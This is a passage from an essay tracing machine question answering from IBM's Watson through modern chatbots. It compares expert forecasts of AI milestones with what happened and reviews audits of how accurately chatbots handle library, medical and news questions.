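In his 2002 argument, Kapor granted that a machine might one day win the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because the game depends on recalling facts. IBM's Watson won it nine years later. Contestants respond to clues that can be about almost anything and often include puns or indirect descriptions, so LUNAR's approach of querying a single database would not have worked.

OPLIN's *Natural language Question Answering*, a bulletin from Ohio's public library network, reports that Watson stored 200 million pages, including all of Wikipedia. It also mentions a question about which African country the greyhound came from, to which Watson's answer was Egypt. In outline, Watson handled such a question in these steps:

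1. It analysed the wording to find what type of answer the question required, here a country in Africa. It could split a complicated question into smaller ones.
2. It searched its stored text for passages about the origin of greyhounds.
3. It collected possible answers from the passages and their titles, often more than a hundred. These might include Egypt, Morocco and Ireland.
4. It put each candidate back into the question ("the greyhound originated in Egypt") and searched for more evidence.
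5. Many separate programs scored each candidate. One might check whether it was the right type of thing, and another how closely the passages matched the question.
6. A statistical model combined the scores into an estimate of the chance that each candidate was correct. IBM had trained the model on thousands of old clues with known answers, so the weights came from data and not from a programmer's judgment.
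7. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its best candidate's chance was high enough.

The sixth step can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose there are only two scores, *t* for type and *e* for evidence, and the model calculates

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), where *z* = 2*t* + 3*e* − 3

(the e with the exponent is the mathematical constant, about 2.718).

| Candidate | Type (*t*) | Evidence (*e*) | *z* | Estimated chance (*p*) |
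|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 85% |
| Morocco | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Ireland | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 35% |

Ireland has plenty of evidence but is not in Africa, while Morocco is in Africa but has little evidence. Neither score alone decides the model's answer, so Ireland could still be chosen, despite being the wrong type, if its evidence were strong enough.

Something similar happened on television when a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" asked for the city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War. The answer was Chicago, but Watson wrote "Toronto", followed by five question marks. Watson gave the category title little weight because IBM's team had found that titles were an unreliable guide to the type of answer. Its confidence was only about 14 percent, and it would normally not have answered, but every contestant must answer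 the final clue of a game.

Watson nevertheless won the two-game match, with $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600. Markoff reported in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (2011) that Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, wrote on his screen that he welcomed "our new computer overlords".

The match was much stronger evidence than LUNAR's test, because the clues could cover any subject and people faced the same ones. But the dollar scores exaggerate Watson's advantage in knowledge, since it could press the buzzer faster and more consistently than its opponents. Those opponents were quiz champions, so the match did not compare Watson with librarians.

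The match also left out most of what happens at a reference desk. The clue writers gave each clue one intended answer, so Watson never had to ask what someone really wanted to know. It did not have to show its sources, notice a false premise, or help someone find material on a subject. Requests for a fact were a small minority in Whitlatch's sample. Watson's ability to estimate its confidence was more relevant to a library, because a librarian should also know when to say "I don't know".

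### Gartner's forecast

Later in 2011 the research company Gartner forecast that natural-language question answering would reach mainstream adoption in five to ten years (2016 to 2021). OPLIN reported the forecast and asked whether computers like Watson would soon replace reference librarians, as in the film *Desk Set*.

Gartner forecast adoption, which can come well before a machine understands language as well as a reference librarian. Millions of people might use a program every day to check facts such as the height of a mountain, even if it could not ask them why they wanted to know.

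## 2012 to 2023: dated milestones from surveys, and the language models that met them

In the spring of 2016, researchers at Oxford, Yale and the forecasting project AI Impacts asked machine learning specialists when a computer would be able to answer questions such as "When does home insurance cover roof replacement?" No program then did this well. Watson had won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011 with short answers, but a good reply to this question has to explain how coverage depends on the policy and what damaged the roof. By the end of 2022, language models could answer it in a few fluent paragraphs.

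### How language models came to answer the roof question

A language model starts as a program for predicting text. Given part of a sentence from a web page or book, its neural network estimates the chance of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the text so far is "Home insurance usually covers roof replacement after a" and the next token is "storm". The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that "storm" gets a slightly higher chance next time. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the chance the network gave to the correct token. If *p* rises from 1 to 20 percent, the error falls from 4.6 to 1.6.

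Repeating this over billions of words rewards anything that makes the next word easier to predict. Much of that is grammar, but some is world knowledge, since storms and fires are discussed differently from old age and neglect in texts about insurance. Nobody has to write such facts down one at a time, as Lenat's team did for Cyc.

A model with only this training is a poor source of answers. Given the roof question, it might continue with "When does home insurance cover water damage?", because web pages often list questions one after another. That is a reasonable prediction, but it doesn't help the person who asked.

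Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that relates each word directly to the other words in a passage and trains efficiently on large amounts of text. Developers then made the models much larger. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion. OpenAI researchers found that prediction error fell smoothly as models grew, roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>−0.076</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters, as long as the models had enough text and computing power. By this formula, a model ten times as large has an error about 16 percent lower.

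Unlike smaller models, GPT-3 could often answer a new question if a user first typed a few questions with their answers, because another answer was the most likely continuation. Larger models also reproduce rarer facts. A small model's answer might mention only that insurance covers storm damage, while a larger model's might add that some policies pay less for an old roof.

Language models improved with more training text as well as more parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) had a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier model Gopher, but it trained on more than four times as much text and performed better.

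The next step was tuning the models to follow instructions. In the version that OpenAI described in early 2022, this had three stages:

1. People write good replies to sample requests, and the model trains on predicting those replies.
2. The model produces several replies to one request, and people rank them. A second network learns to score replies in a way that matches the rankings.
3. The model replies to new requests, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

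If *z* is the first reply's score minus the second's, the formula from the Watson example estimates the chance that a person prefers the first reply. For example, if a reply that explains which causes of damage insurers cover scores 2 and a list of further questions scores 0, the estimated chance that a person prefers the explanation is 88 percent.

OpenAI's raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. This suggests that tuning mostly made existing abilities easier to use. Tuning can teach a model to ask "What damaged the roof?", as a librarian would in a reference interview, but only if the raters prefer a question to an immediate answer. Raters who don't check the facts may also reward confident mistakes.

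A tuned model still has no access to a policy missing from its training text, and no page to cite. Retrieval addresses both problems by finding documents before the model answers. In one common method, a program converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and the model bases its answer on them. A passage about "claims for hail-damaged shingles" can match the roof question without sharing a word with it. The word-counting search engines of the 1990s would have given that passage a score of zero. The model can then use the insurer's current terms and name the page they came from.

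In 2021 OpenAI built a system of this kind, WebGPT, which searched the web and wrote answers with references. The company tested it on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the forum's most popular ones 69 percent of the time, and to answers written by people using the same search tools 56 percent of the time. Those people were not experts on each topic, so WebGPT had not yet passed the test described in the 2016 survey.

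### What the 2016 survey asked

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 responded, or 21 percent. The survey had 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and each person gave dates for a random four. Three milestones were close to the work of a reference desk:

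- Answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question better than an expert on the topic who also has internet access. One example was how many species of lizard live in Great Britain.
- Do the same for open-ended factual questions, such as the one about the roof.
- Give good answers to factual questions with no definite correct answer, such as "Is the thylacine extinct?"

The first two required the machine to find its answers on the internet. These are much better resolution criteria than RAND's "automatic libraries". They are also stricter than the librarian standard in one way, because reference librarians are usually not experts on the topic. But they omit the reference interview, since each question is already complete. The survey's closest milestone to a reference interview was telephone banking, which included helping customers with unusual requests.

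AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A milestone could therefore be met before anyone had built a machine that did the task.

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two groups' answers were inconsistent. For writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade, the first group's median answer was a 50 percent chance within seven years, while the second group's was only a 25 percent chance within ten.

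Grace and colleagues combined the two groups by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. If three people's curves put the chance of a task being achieved by 2026 at 80, 50 and 20 percent, the average would be 50 percent and the combined date would be 2026. Only 38 to 47 people answered for each of the three question-answering milestones, so the dates are fairly rough.

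### What librarians expected in 2017

A year later, in *Librarians' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Impact on the Profession*, Wood and Evans (2018) asked librarians similar questions through professional mailing lists. They used Watson as their example of AI because it answered questions, as librarians do. Between 307 and 341 people answered each question.

The clearest forecast was that libraries would be using such "supercomputers" in about 30 years, or around 2047. A majority of the 214 respondents gave this a 90 percent probability, so it is not a median forecast. The RAND experts' 90 percent dates were typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50 percent dates. If the same ratio held here, the 50 percent date would have been about 2034, but this is only a guess.

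The librarians were also forecasting use rather than ability, and a library could use a machine long before it matched the staff. This makes their forecast look even more cautious, because people could ask ChatGPT reference questions five years after the survey. But respondents may have pictured libraries buying a room-sized computer like the one on television, which is not how the technology arrived.

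About 56 percent of the librarians expected AI to transform librarianship, and 44 percent expected little or no effect. Most either did not think AI would replace librarians or did not know. More than three-quarters had never read an article on the subject in their professional literature. Wood and Evans called this complacency and expected libraries to need fewer librarians within ten years because of AI. They also cited a report from the New Media Consortium, an education technology group, that expected libraries to adopt AI in four to five years. That forecast was much closer to the arrival of ChatGPT than the librarians' own date, though it covered adoption of AI in general.

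### How the dates moved

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a related survey in late 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that several near-term milestones had moved closer since 2016. AI Impacts cautions that the survey's dates are hard to compare with those from the other surveys because many questions were worded differently.

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts repeated its own survey with the same wording. It contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 738 responded, or 17 percent. The blogger Scott Alexander compared the two sets of dates in an essay for Asterisk magazine and judged when each milestone had been met. The table combines the dates from Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, with the 2016 dates that Grace and colleagues calculated from both forms of the question:

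| Milestone | 2016 survey, people asked for a year | 2016 survey, both groups combined | 2022 survey | Year met, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 or 2027 | 2022 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
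| Telephone banking | 2022 | 2024 | 2027 | not yet in 2023 |
| Translation as good as an untrained bilingual's | 2023 | 2024 | 2027 | not yet in 2023 |

All six dates moved later between the surveys, even though language models had improved greatly. Researchers asked in 2016 to name a year thought machines were five years from answering factoid questions, and those asked in 2022 thought it would take another four or five.

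Alexander suggests that many respondents had no detailed view and chose a wait that sounded reasonable. He compares this to Platt's Law, the joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. If people say "about five years" to mean that a problem is hard but solvable, they will say it in any year. Across all 32 milestones, the median date moved three years later in six years, about halfway between no change, as a fixed date would give, and the six years that a fixed wait would give. Alexander's explanation fits the factoid and no-definite-answer milestones well, but it fits open-ended questions poorly because their date moved by only one year.

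The third survey followed in October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) recruited from six publication venues instead of two and paid respondents $50. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15 percent. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each task received around 250 estimates, several times as many as in 2016.

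This time, dates for 21 of the 32 repeated milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later. Among people asked for a year, excluding extreme answers, the expected date moved about 1.6 years closer for factoid questions, 2.3 for open-ended questions and 5 for questions with no definite answer. The change for factoid questions is small enough to be due to chance. Respondents still expected each of the three milestones to reach even odds of being met at some point in the next ten years, although Alexander considered them already met.

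None of the surveys included a question about when machines could do a reference librarian's job. The job falls under a broader question about when machines could do every human occupation better and more cheaply, and its individual tasks fall under a separate question about every human task. In 2023 the combined forecasts were 2116 for all occupations and 2047 for all tasks, a gap of 69 years, although the two questions describe nearly the same event.

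*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the two questions and used medians instead of averages, which gave a date of 2073. It also found that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1 and 60 percent. Surveys like these seem much more useful for specific tasks than for whole jobs.

### Who decides that a milestone has been met

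Alexander counted six 2016 forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, and concluded that the experts had no consistent bias. But at least seven seem to have been too early by the dates he prints, including the forecast for factoid questions, which was one year early.

Of the 32 milestones in his table, 11 had dates up to 2023, and only five of those had happened. The other 21 had later dates, but six of them had already happened. Most of the six overdue milestones involved games or robots, such as beating people at *Angry Birds* or folding laundry, while most of the six early ones involved language or code. The experts were too optimistic about some tasks that sounded easy and too pessimistic about several kinds of language use. A count made in 2023 also could not include any forecasts for 2026 that later proved too early.

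The tally depends on which form of the question the scorer uses. Alexander used the answers of people asked for a year, and praised the panel for getting the essay date exactly right. With the combined dates, the essay forecast was about three years too late, and the factoid forecast was one year too late instead of one year too early.

It also depends on judgments about what the machines had done. Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the same survey and agreed that AI could answer all three kinds of question. But in February 2023 he judged that it could not yet write the essay, a milestone Alexander counted as met that year.

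Levermore used a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A perfect score is 0, and giving every event a 50 percent chance scores 0.25. He took the most recent of the three probabilities that the panel had reached after five and a half years. This gives factoid questions 50 percent and open-ended questions 10 percent:

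- For factoid questions, (1 − 0.5)<sup>2</sup> = 0.25.
- For open-ended questions, (1 − 0.1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.81.
- For the essay, also at 10 percent but not achieved, (0 − 0.1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01.

The average score over all 32 milestones was 0.21. If Levermore had counted the essay as achieved, its score would have been 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the average would have risen to about 0.235. Changing that one disputed ruling would have removed more than half of the experts' advantage over someone who answered "50 percent" to everything and so scored 0.25. Levermore reversed two other rulings within days of publication, which worsened the average from 0.19 to 0.21.

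His method was somewhat harsh on the panel, because a task with a 10 percent chance at five years and a 50 percent chance at ten counted as 10 percent for all the years between. Even so, the panel's dates scored better than the alternatives he tried. Scores were worse when he multiplied or divided every wait by 1.5, and worse still, at 0.31, when he shuffled the dates among the milestones. By his count, ten milestones had happened, and the panel had expected about nine. The 2016 respondents seem to have had some knowledge of how fast the field was moving, but these results don't show that they could date a particular milestone to the year.

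A better objection to the rulings on question answering is that the first version of ChatGPT, which Alexander reports judges credited with five new milestones, could not search the web. The survey required a machine to answer *any* easily Googleable question better than an expert, "having found the answers on the internet". A model that answers from memory and sometimes invents facts does not meet that description. WebGPT did search the web, but nobody had shown that it beat experts.

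A defender of the rulings could point to the word "feasible", since by late 2022 a leading laboratory could have combined a model like ChatGPT with a search engine within a year, as several companies did in 2023. Such systems could give good answers to most of these questions, but that does not establish that they could beat an expert on every one, so 2022 seems too early for the first two milestones if the wording is taken literally. The third required only "good answers", so 2022 is much easier to defend there.

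How strictly the milestones are read matters most for the 2022 panel, which does badly in Alexander's scoring. Nine milestones came earlier than the panel expected and none came later, and respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of coming so early. Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with answering all three kinds of question about three months after the survey closed, whereas the panel had expected this to take between four and ten years. A strict reading of "any" and "better than an expert" would make 2027 a much more reasonable forecast for the first two kinds.

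In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, and Alexander's judges agreed that this met the poker milestone. Yet in 2022 the panel still expected the milestone to be met in 2027. Some respondents may have assumed that a question about the future could not concern something already done, but others had probably not followed progress outside their own specialities.

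### Forecasting contests on exam questions

Forecasting a score on a fixed test can reduce arguments about whether the forecast came true. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, announced the results of a prize contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on several AI tests. One was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. GPT-3 had scored 43.9 percent when the test appeared in 2020.

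The forecasters expected the best score on MMLU to be 57.1 percent by the end of June 2022, but Chinchilla reached 67.5 percent. Their forecast for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was much less accurate. They expected 12.7 percent, and a Google model scored 50.3 percent. Steinhardt had found their longer-range MATH forecasts surprisingly optimistic when he first saw them. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU.

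The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, ran a larger contest from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts, only some of whom specialised in AI. Participants debated in teams and could revise their forecasts. Besides answering many questions about risks to humanity, they predicted the best scores on three AI tests by June 2025, and whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then or soon after.

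In 2025 the institute compared these forecasts with the results. By that time the best models were scoring around 90 percent on MMLU. These were the average chances that each group had given to the outcomes:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Best MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
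| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. These four results are weak evidence that experts forecast AI better, because all four depended on the same general improvement in language models, and anyone who expected it would have done well on the whole set. Alexander describes a larger comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who examined 56 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. On those questions, the site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies, but by a smaller margin than across all 1,373 questions.

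MMLU removes most of the dispute over whether a machine has succeeded, but it resembles a reference librarian's work less than the milestones in the Grace surveys do. Each question lists the correct answer among four options, and the machine does not have to find a source. QuALITY is a little closer because the machine must read a long passage before answering, but the testers have already chosen the passage.

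## 2022 to December 2026: how well machines do reference work

Unlike exam questions, many library questions are unclearly worded and have no known answer. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, a music librarian at McGill University in Montreal began testing it on questions people had emailed to the library. The test, reported in *How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries?* (Lai, 2023), used all 58 questions from the previous six months, which ranged from noise complaints to the premiere date of a Beethoven concerto.

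### Real library questions

Lai scored each answer from 1 (poor) to 3 (good) for whether it addressed the whole question, whether it was accurate, and whether it offered further help, such as a referral. These were the average scores:

| Type of question | Number | Completeness | Accuracy | Further help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities and equipment | 5 | 2.80 | 2.20 | 2.60 |
| Other, such as jobs and donations | 10 | 2.70 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
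| Purchase requests | 7 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| Library accounts and policies | 8 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Finding a particular title | 15 | 2.47 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Research | 10 | 2.70 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Trouble with online resources | 3 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| All questions | 58 | 2.52 | 1.79 | 1.91 |

ChatGPT fully addressed 42 of the 58 questions, but only nine answers were entirely accurate. One person wanted a recording of a Mozart quintet by the Menuhin Ensemble, which a friend had heard on the radio. ChatGPT made up an answer, saying the ensemble was a student group at McGill University. A library staff member worked out that the friend might have meant the clarinettist Anthony McGill, not the university, and suggested a live recording of him playing the piece.

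This version of ChatGPT could not search the web or the library's catalogue, so it could not check whether the library owned a book. Lai graded ChatGPT's answers but did not score the staff's replies in the same way. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Yang and Mason, 2024) compared ChatGPT with librarians on 30 randomly chosen questions that Rider University's libraries received in the summer of 2023. The librarians clearly outperformed ChatGPT.

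In *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions*, Shen (2026) reviews a follow-up study at Rider by Sharon Whitfield and Sharon Yang. They asked four chatbots 28 questions from 2023 and 2024 chats and rated the answers out of 10 for accuracy, relevance, friendliness and instructiveness. Gemini earned 53 percent of the possible points, GPT-4 48 percent, GPT-3.5 45 percent and Copilot 39 percent. The raters did reference work at Rider and knew which chatbot had written each answer. The chatbots received only the opening question from each chat, so the test left out any exchange that followed.

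These results are out of date, because companies have since replaced all of these models several times. A better comparison comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where medical librarians summarise research for clinicians. In an earlier test there, the hospital's private version of GPT-4 answered real questions from clinicians. About 83 percent of its answers contained everything the librarians considered most critical, but some of the references it gave did not exist.

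Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, then compared the librarians' summaries with answers that five public chatbots gave in early 2025. There were 45 questions and so 225 chatbot answers:

- 47 matched the librarian's summary on every point.
- 151 agreed on every point they shared, but the chatbot, the librarian or both had added something.
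- 26 disagreed on one point.
- One, from ChatGPT, did not agree on any point.

The chatbots' answers contradicted nothing in the librarian's summary 88 percent of the time. The librarians added material more often than the chatbots did, but their summaries averaged 1,668 words, while the chatbots' averages ran from 286 to 497. In the past, a summary had taken the team about eight hours. The test was easier than work at a reference desk because chatbots had written the questions in a tidy format that names the patient, treatment, comparison and outcome. The librarian who wrote each summary also helped grade the chatbots against it, and the team did not decide which was right when the two differed.

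No published study seems to have run the fairer test, in which judges compare answers from a late-2026 model and from librarians to a representative sample of desk questions, without knowing who wrote which. The questions for such a test already exist in library chat transcripts, nearly 35,000 of which Croxton, Church-Duran and colleagues (2026) have analysed to find out which parts of the work software could take over.

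### Finding the right source

Tests with web search are more recent and much larger. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reports in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Each question had five options and concerned a detail, such as the city hosting a round of peace talks. The models had finished training before the events happened, so they had to find most of the answers online.

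| Chatbot | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (an older, smaller model) | 69.0% |

In a similar test in 2022, the best systems scored roughly 60 percent. But when Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87 percent to about 71 percent. That is about twice the 34.2 percent that Canadian librarians scored on Dilevko and Dolan's questions about the news, but the questions were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

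In 39 percent of the errors, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in 33 percent it found a source on the right topic but with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered from English pages that gave 10 to 12 percent. Only 3 percent of the errors came from misreading the right source. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. By 2026 the machines read very well, and their main weakness was choosing sources, which is much of a reference librarian's skill.

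Research agents, which run many searches before they answer, can already search more persistently than most people. In 2025 OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. People working without AI for up to two hours per question solved 29 percent of the questions they tried. OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved 51.5 percent, while GPT-4o with ordinary browsing solved 1.9 percent. Later agents have scored higher than Deep Research. The people were not librarians, and the questions were deliberately obscure.

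### Whether the source supports the answer

Chatbots name their sources more often than librarians do, though a citation only helps if the page exists and supports the claim. Suzgun and colleagues asked the six chatbots they tested for sources, and the chatbots cited at least one web page in 85 to 98 percent of their responses. The librarians whom Agosto and Anderton telephoned named a source in 31 percent of calls.

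Chatbots without web search often invented references. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) quotes Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University, who said that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain any citation a visitor brought her existed somewhere. Now she can only tell people that she looked where the article should be and couldn't find it.

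Web search reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Every ChatGPT answer in Blasingame and colleagues' study linked to its references, as did 91 percent of Gemini's and 60 percent of Grok's. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, got much worse results when he asked seven chatbots for Quebec's main news each day for a month in 2025. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, only 311 of the chatbots' 839 links led to an actual article, and 142 of those articles fully matched the chatbot's summary.

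Google's AI Overviews, the short answers above its search results, reach far more people than any research agent. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected them for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They used a program to check each cited statement against its sources and, after correcting the total for the program's mistakes, estimated that the sources supported only 56.7 percent of the statements. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended.

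In an earlier and much more favourable audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), about 11 percent of 98,020 claims lacked support in the cited pages. The searches in that audit were not medical, which may explain part of the gap. Its checking program was also occasionally too generous, while the one that Agnoli and colleagues used was usually too strict when its verdict differed from people's, although they tried to correct for this.

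Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against physicians' lists of what a good answer should include. The overviews earned 54 percent of the points for accuracy and 22 percent for completeness. Accuracy was unrelated to whether the cited pages supported the overview, so a reader cannot take good citations as a sign of a correct answer. The longer and riskier questions were the most likely to get an overview with no sources.

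### Audits of answers about news

Chatbots have done worse when graded by journalists than on multiple-choice tests. For the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), staff at 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 percent and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. Of Gemini's answers, 76 percent had significant problems, mostly because of poor sourcing. Including minor faults, 81 percent of all answers had a problem, according to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*.

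In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 questions put to four chatbots. Forum AI used its own model to grade the answers, which could fail for inaccuracy, bias or poor sources. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that 90 percent of answers about elections failed. Nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error.

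These figures can be consistent with the 90 to 95 percent scores of the best chatbots in February 2026. If each claim in an answer has a 95 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). A librarian who gives a one-line answer and a book makes fewer claims, and so has fewer chances to be wrong.

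The British charity Full Fact got better results when its staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes reliable answers to many of the questions, but also old figures presented as current and rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as applying to all of it.

### Knowing when not to answer

A librarian who cannot find an answer should say so and refer the person elsewhere. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures whether models admit they don't know with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory. When a model fails to answer correctly, it has either guessed or declined to answer, and its hallucination rate is the share of these failures in which it guessed. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence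 Index* (November 2026). A month earlier, it reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

People easily mistake this for the share of all answers that are wrong. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 59 | 41 | 59 / (59 + 41) = 59% |
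| Model B | 400 | 66 | 534 | 66 / (66 + 534) = 11% |

Model A has the much higher rate but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Model B is safer in one way, since 86 percent of the answers it gives are correct and it declines most of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A library might prefer either model, depending on whether someone is available to take the questions the model declines.

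The same formula gives a rate of 64 percent for the library staff in Hernon and McClure's covert test, who failed on 149 questions and gave wrong answers to 96 of them. The questions were different and the staff could consult reference books, so this figure can't be used to rank librarians against models, but it suggests that guessing was common at reference desks long before chatbots.

Web search helps a model more than its hallucination rate shows. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 on 91 questions about details in biology papers. From memory, the model answered all 91 and got 16 right. With web search, it answered 84 and got 64 right. Its wrong answers fell from 75 to 20, but its hallucination rate fell only from 100 to 74 percent.

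Questions with a false premise are harder because the chatbot has to correct the premise. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in their news questions, chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 percent fell to 19 to 70 percent. The most vulnerable one accepted the invented facts 64 percent of the time.

Chatbots did far better in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the testers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 responses (7 percent), compared with 18 of 120 results pages (15 percent) for four search engines.

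The most likely reason for the difference is that journalists and fact-checkers had already debunked many of these stories, so the chatbots could find the correction. People at a reference desk often misremember a detail, and there is usually no published correction for one person's mistake. Lai's Mozart question may have been an example.

A machine that can't answer a question should also refer the person to someone who can. In Lai's test, ChatGPT often sent people to departments that didn't exist, and it once gave a former student who wanted a recording of their own composition the telephone number of a neurological institute. A library can largely fix this by giving the machine a correct list of contacts.

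### The reference interview

Most of the tests above begin with a complete question, so we learn little from them about whether a machine would find out that the person asking about the place called P has rats in the grain. Two studies from 2025 come closer to testing this. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh and colleagues compared records of people talking to language models with conversations between people. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request.

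In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues gave 15 models tasks such as writing code or summarising documents. A simulated user gave all the details at once in one version of each task and over several turns in another. Scores averaged 39 percent lower in the second version. The models tended to guess the missing details, attempt a full answer too early and then stick to it. Library visitors also reveal what they need gradually, so a machine with this habit would often answer their first question without finding out what they really wanted to know.

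The habit is partly a product choice, since developers can change what training rewards or instruct the model to ask questions. Deep Research usually asks about the scope of a task before it starts, much as Feldman's imaginary Alvin did.

Carnegie Mellon University's librarians wrote such instructions for ScottAI, an agent that searches the library's catalogue, databases and archives. CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) describes a user asking ScottAI for research by Charles M. Eastman on computer models of buildings. ScottAI first found a newspaper columnist called Charles M. Blow, detected the mismatch and asked for clarification. It eventually sent the user to an index they hadn't asked for, CumInCAD, which covers research on computer-aided architecture.

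This is real reference interviewing, but it is a single success, and the library that built the system chose it. The same article also describes a failure in February 2026, when ScottAI generated the claim that the library offered an audiobook service, based on a 2019 news item, and repeated it when the user questioned it. Nobody seems to have measured how often current models uncover a person's unstated purpose, as Taylor wanted librarians to do.

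### The outcome of Turing's forecast

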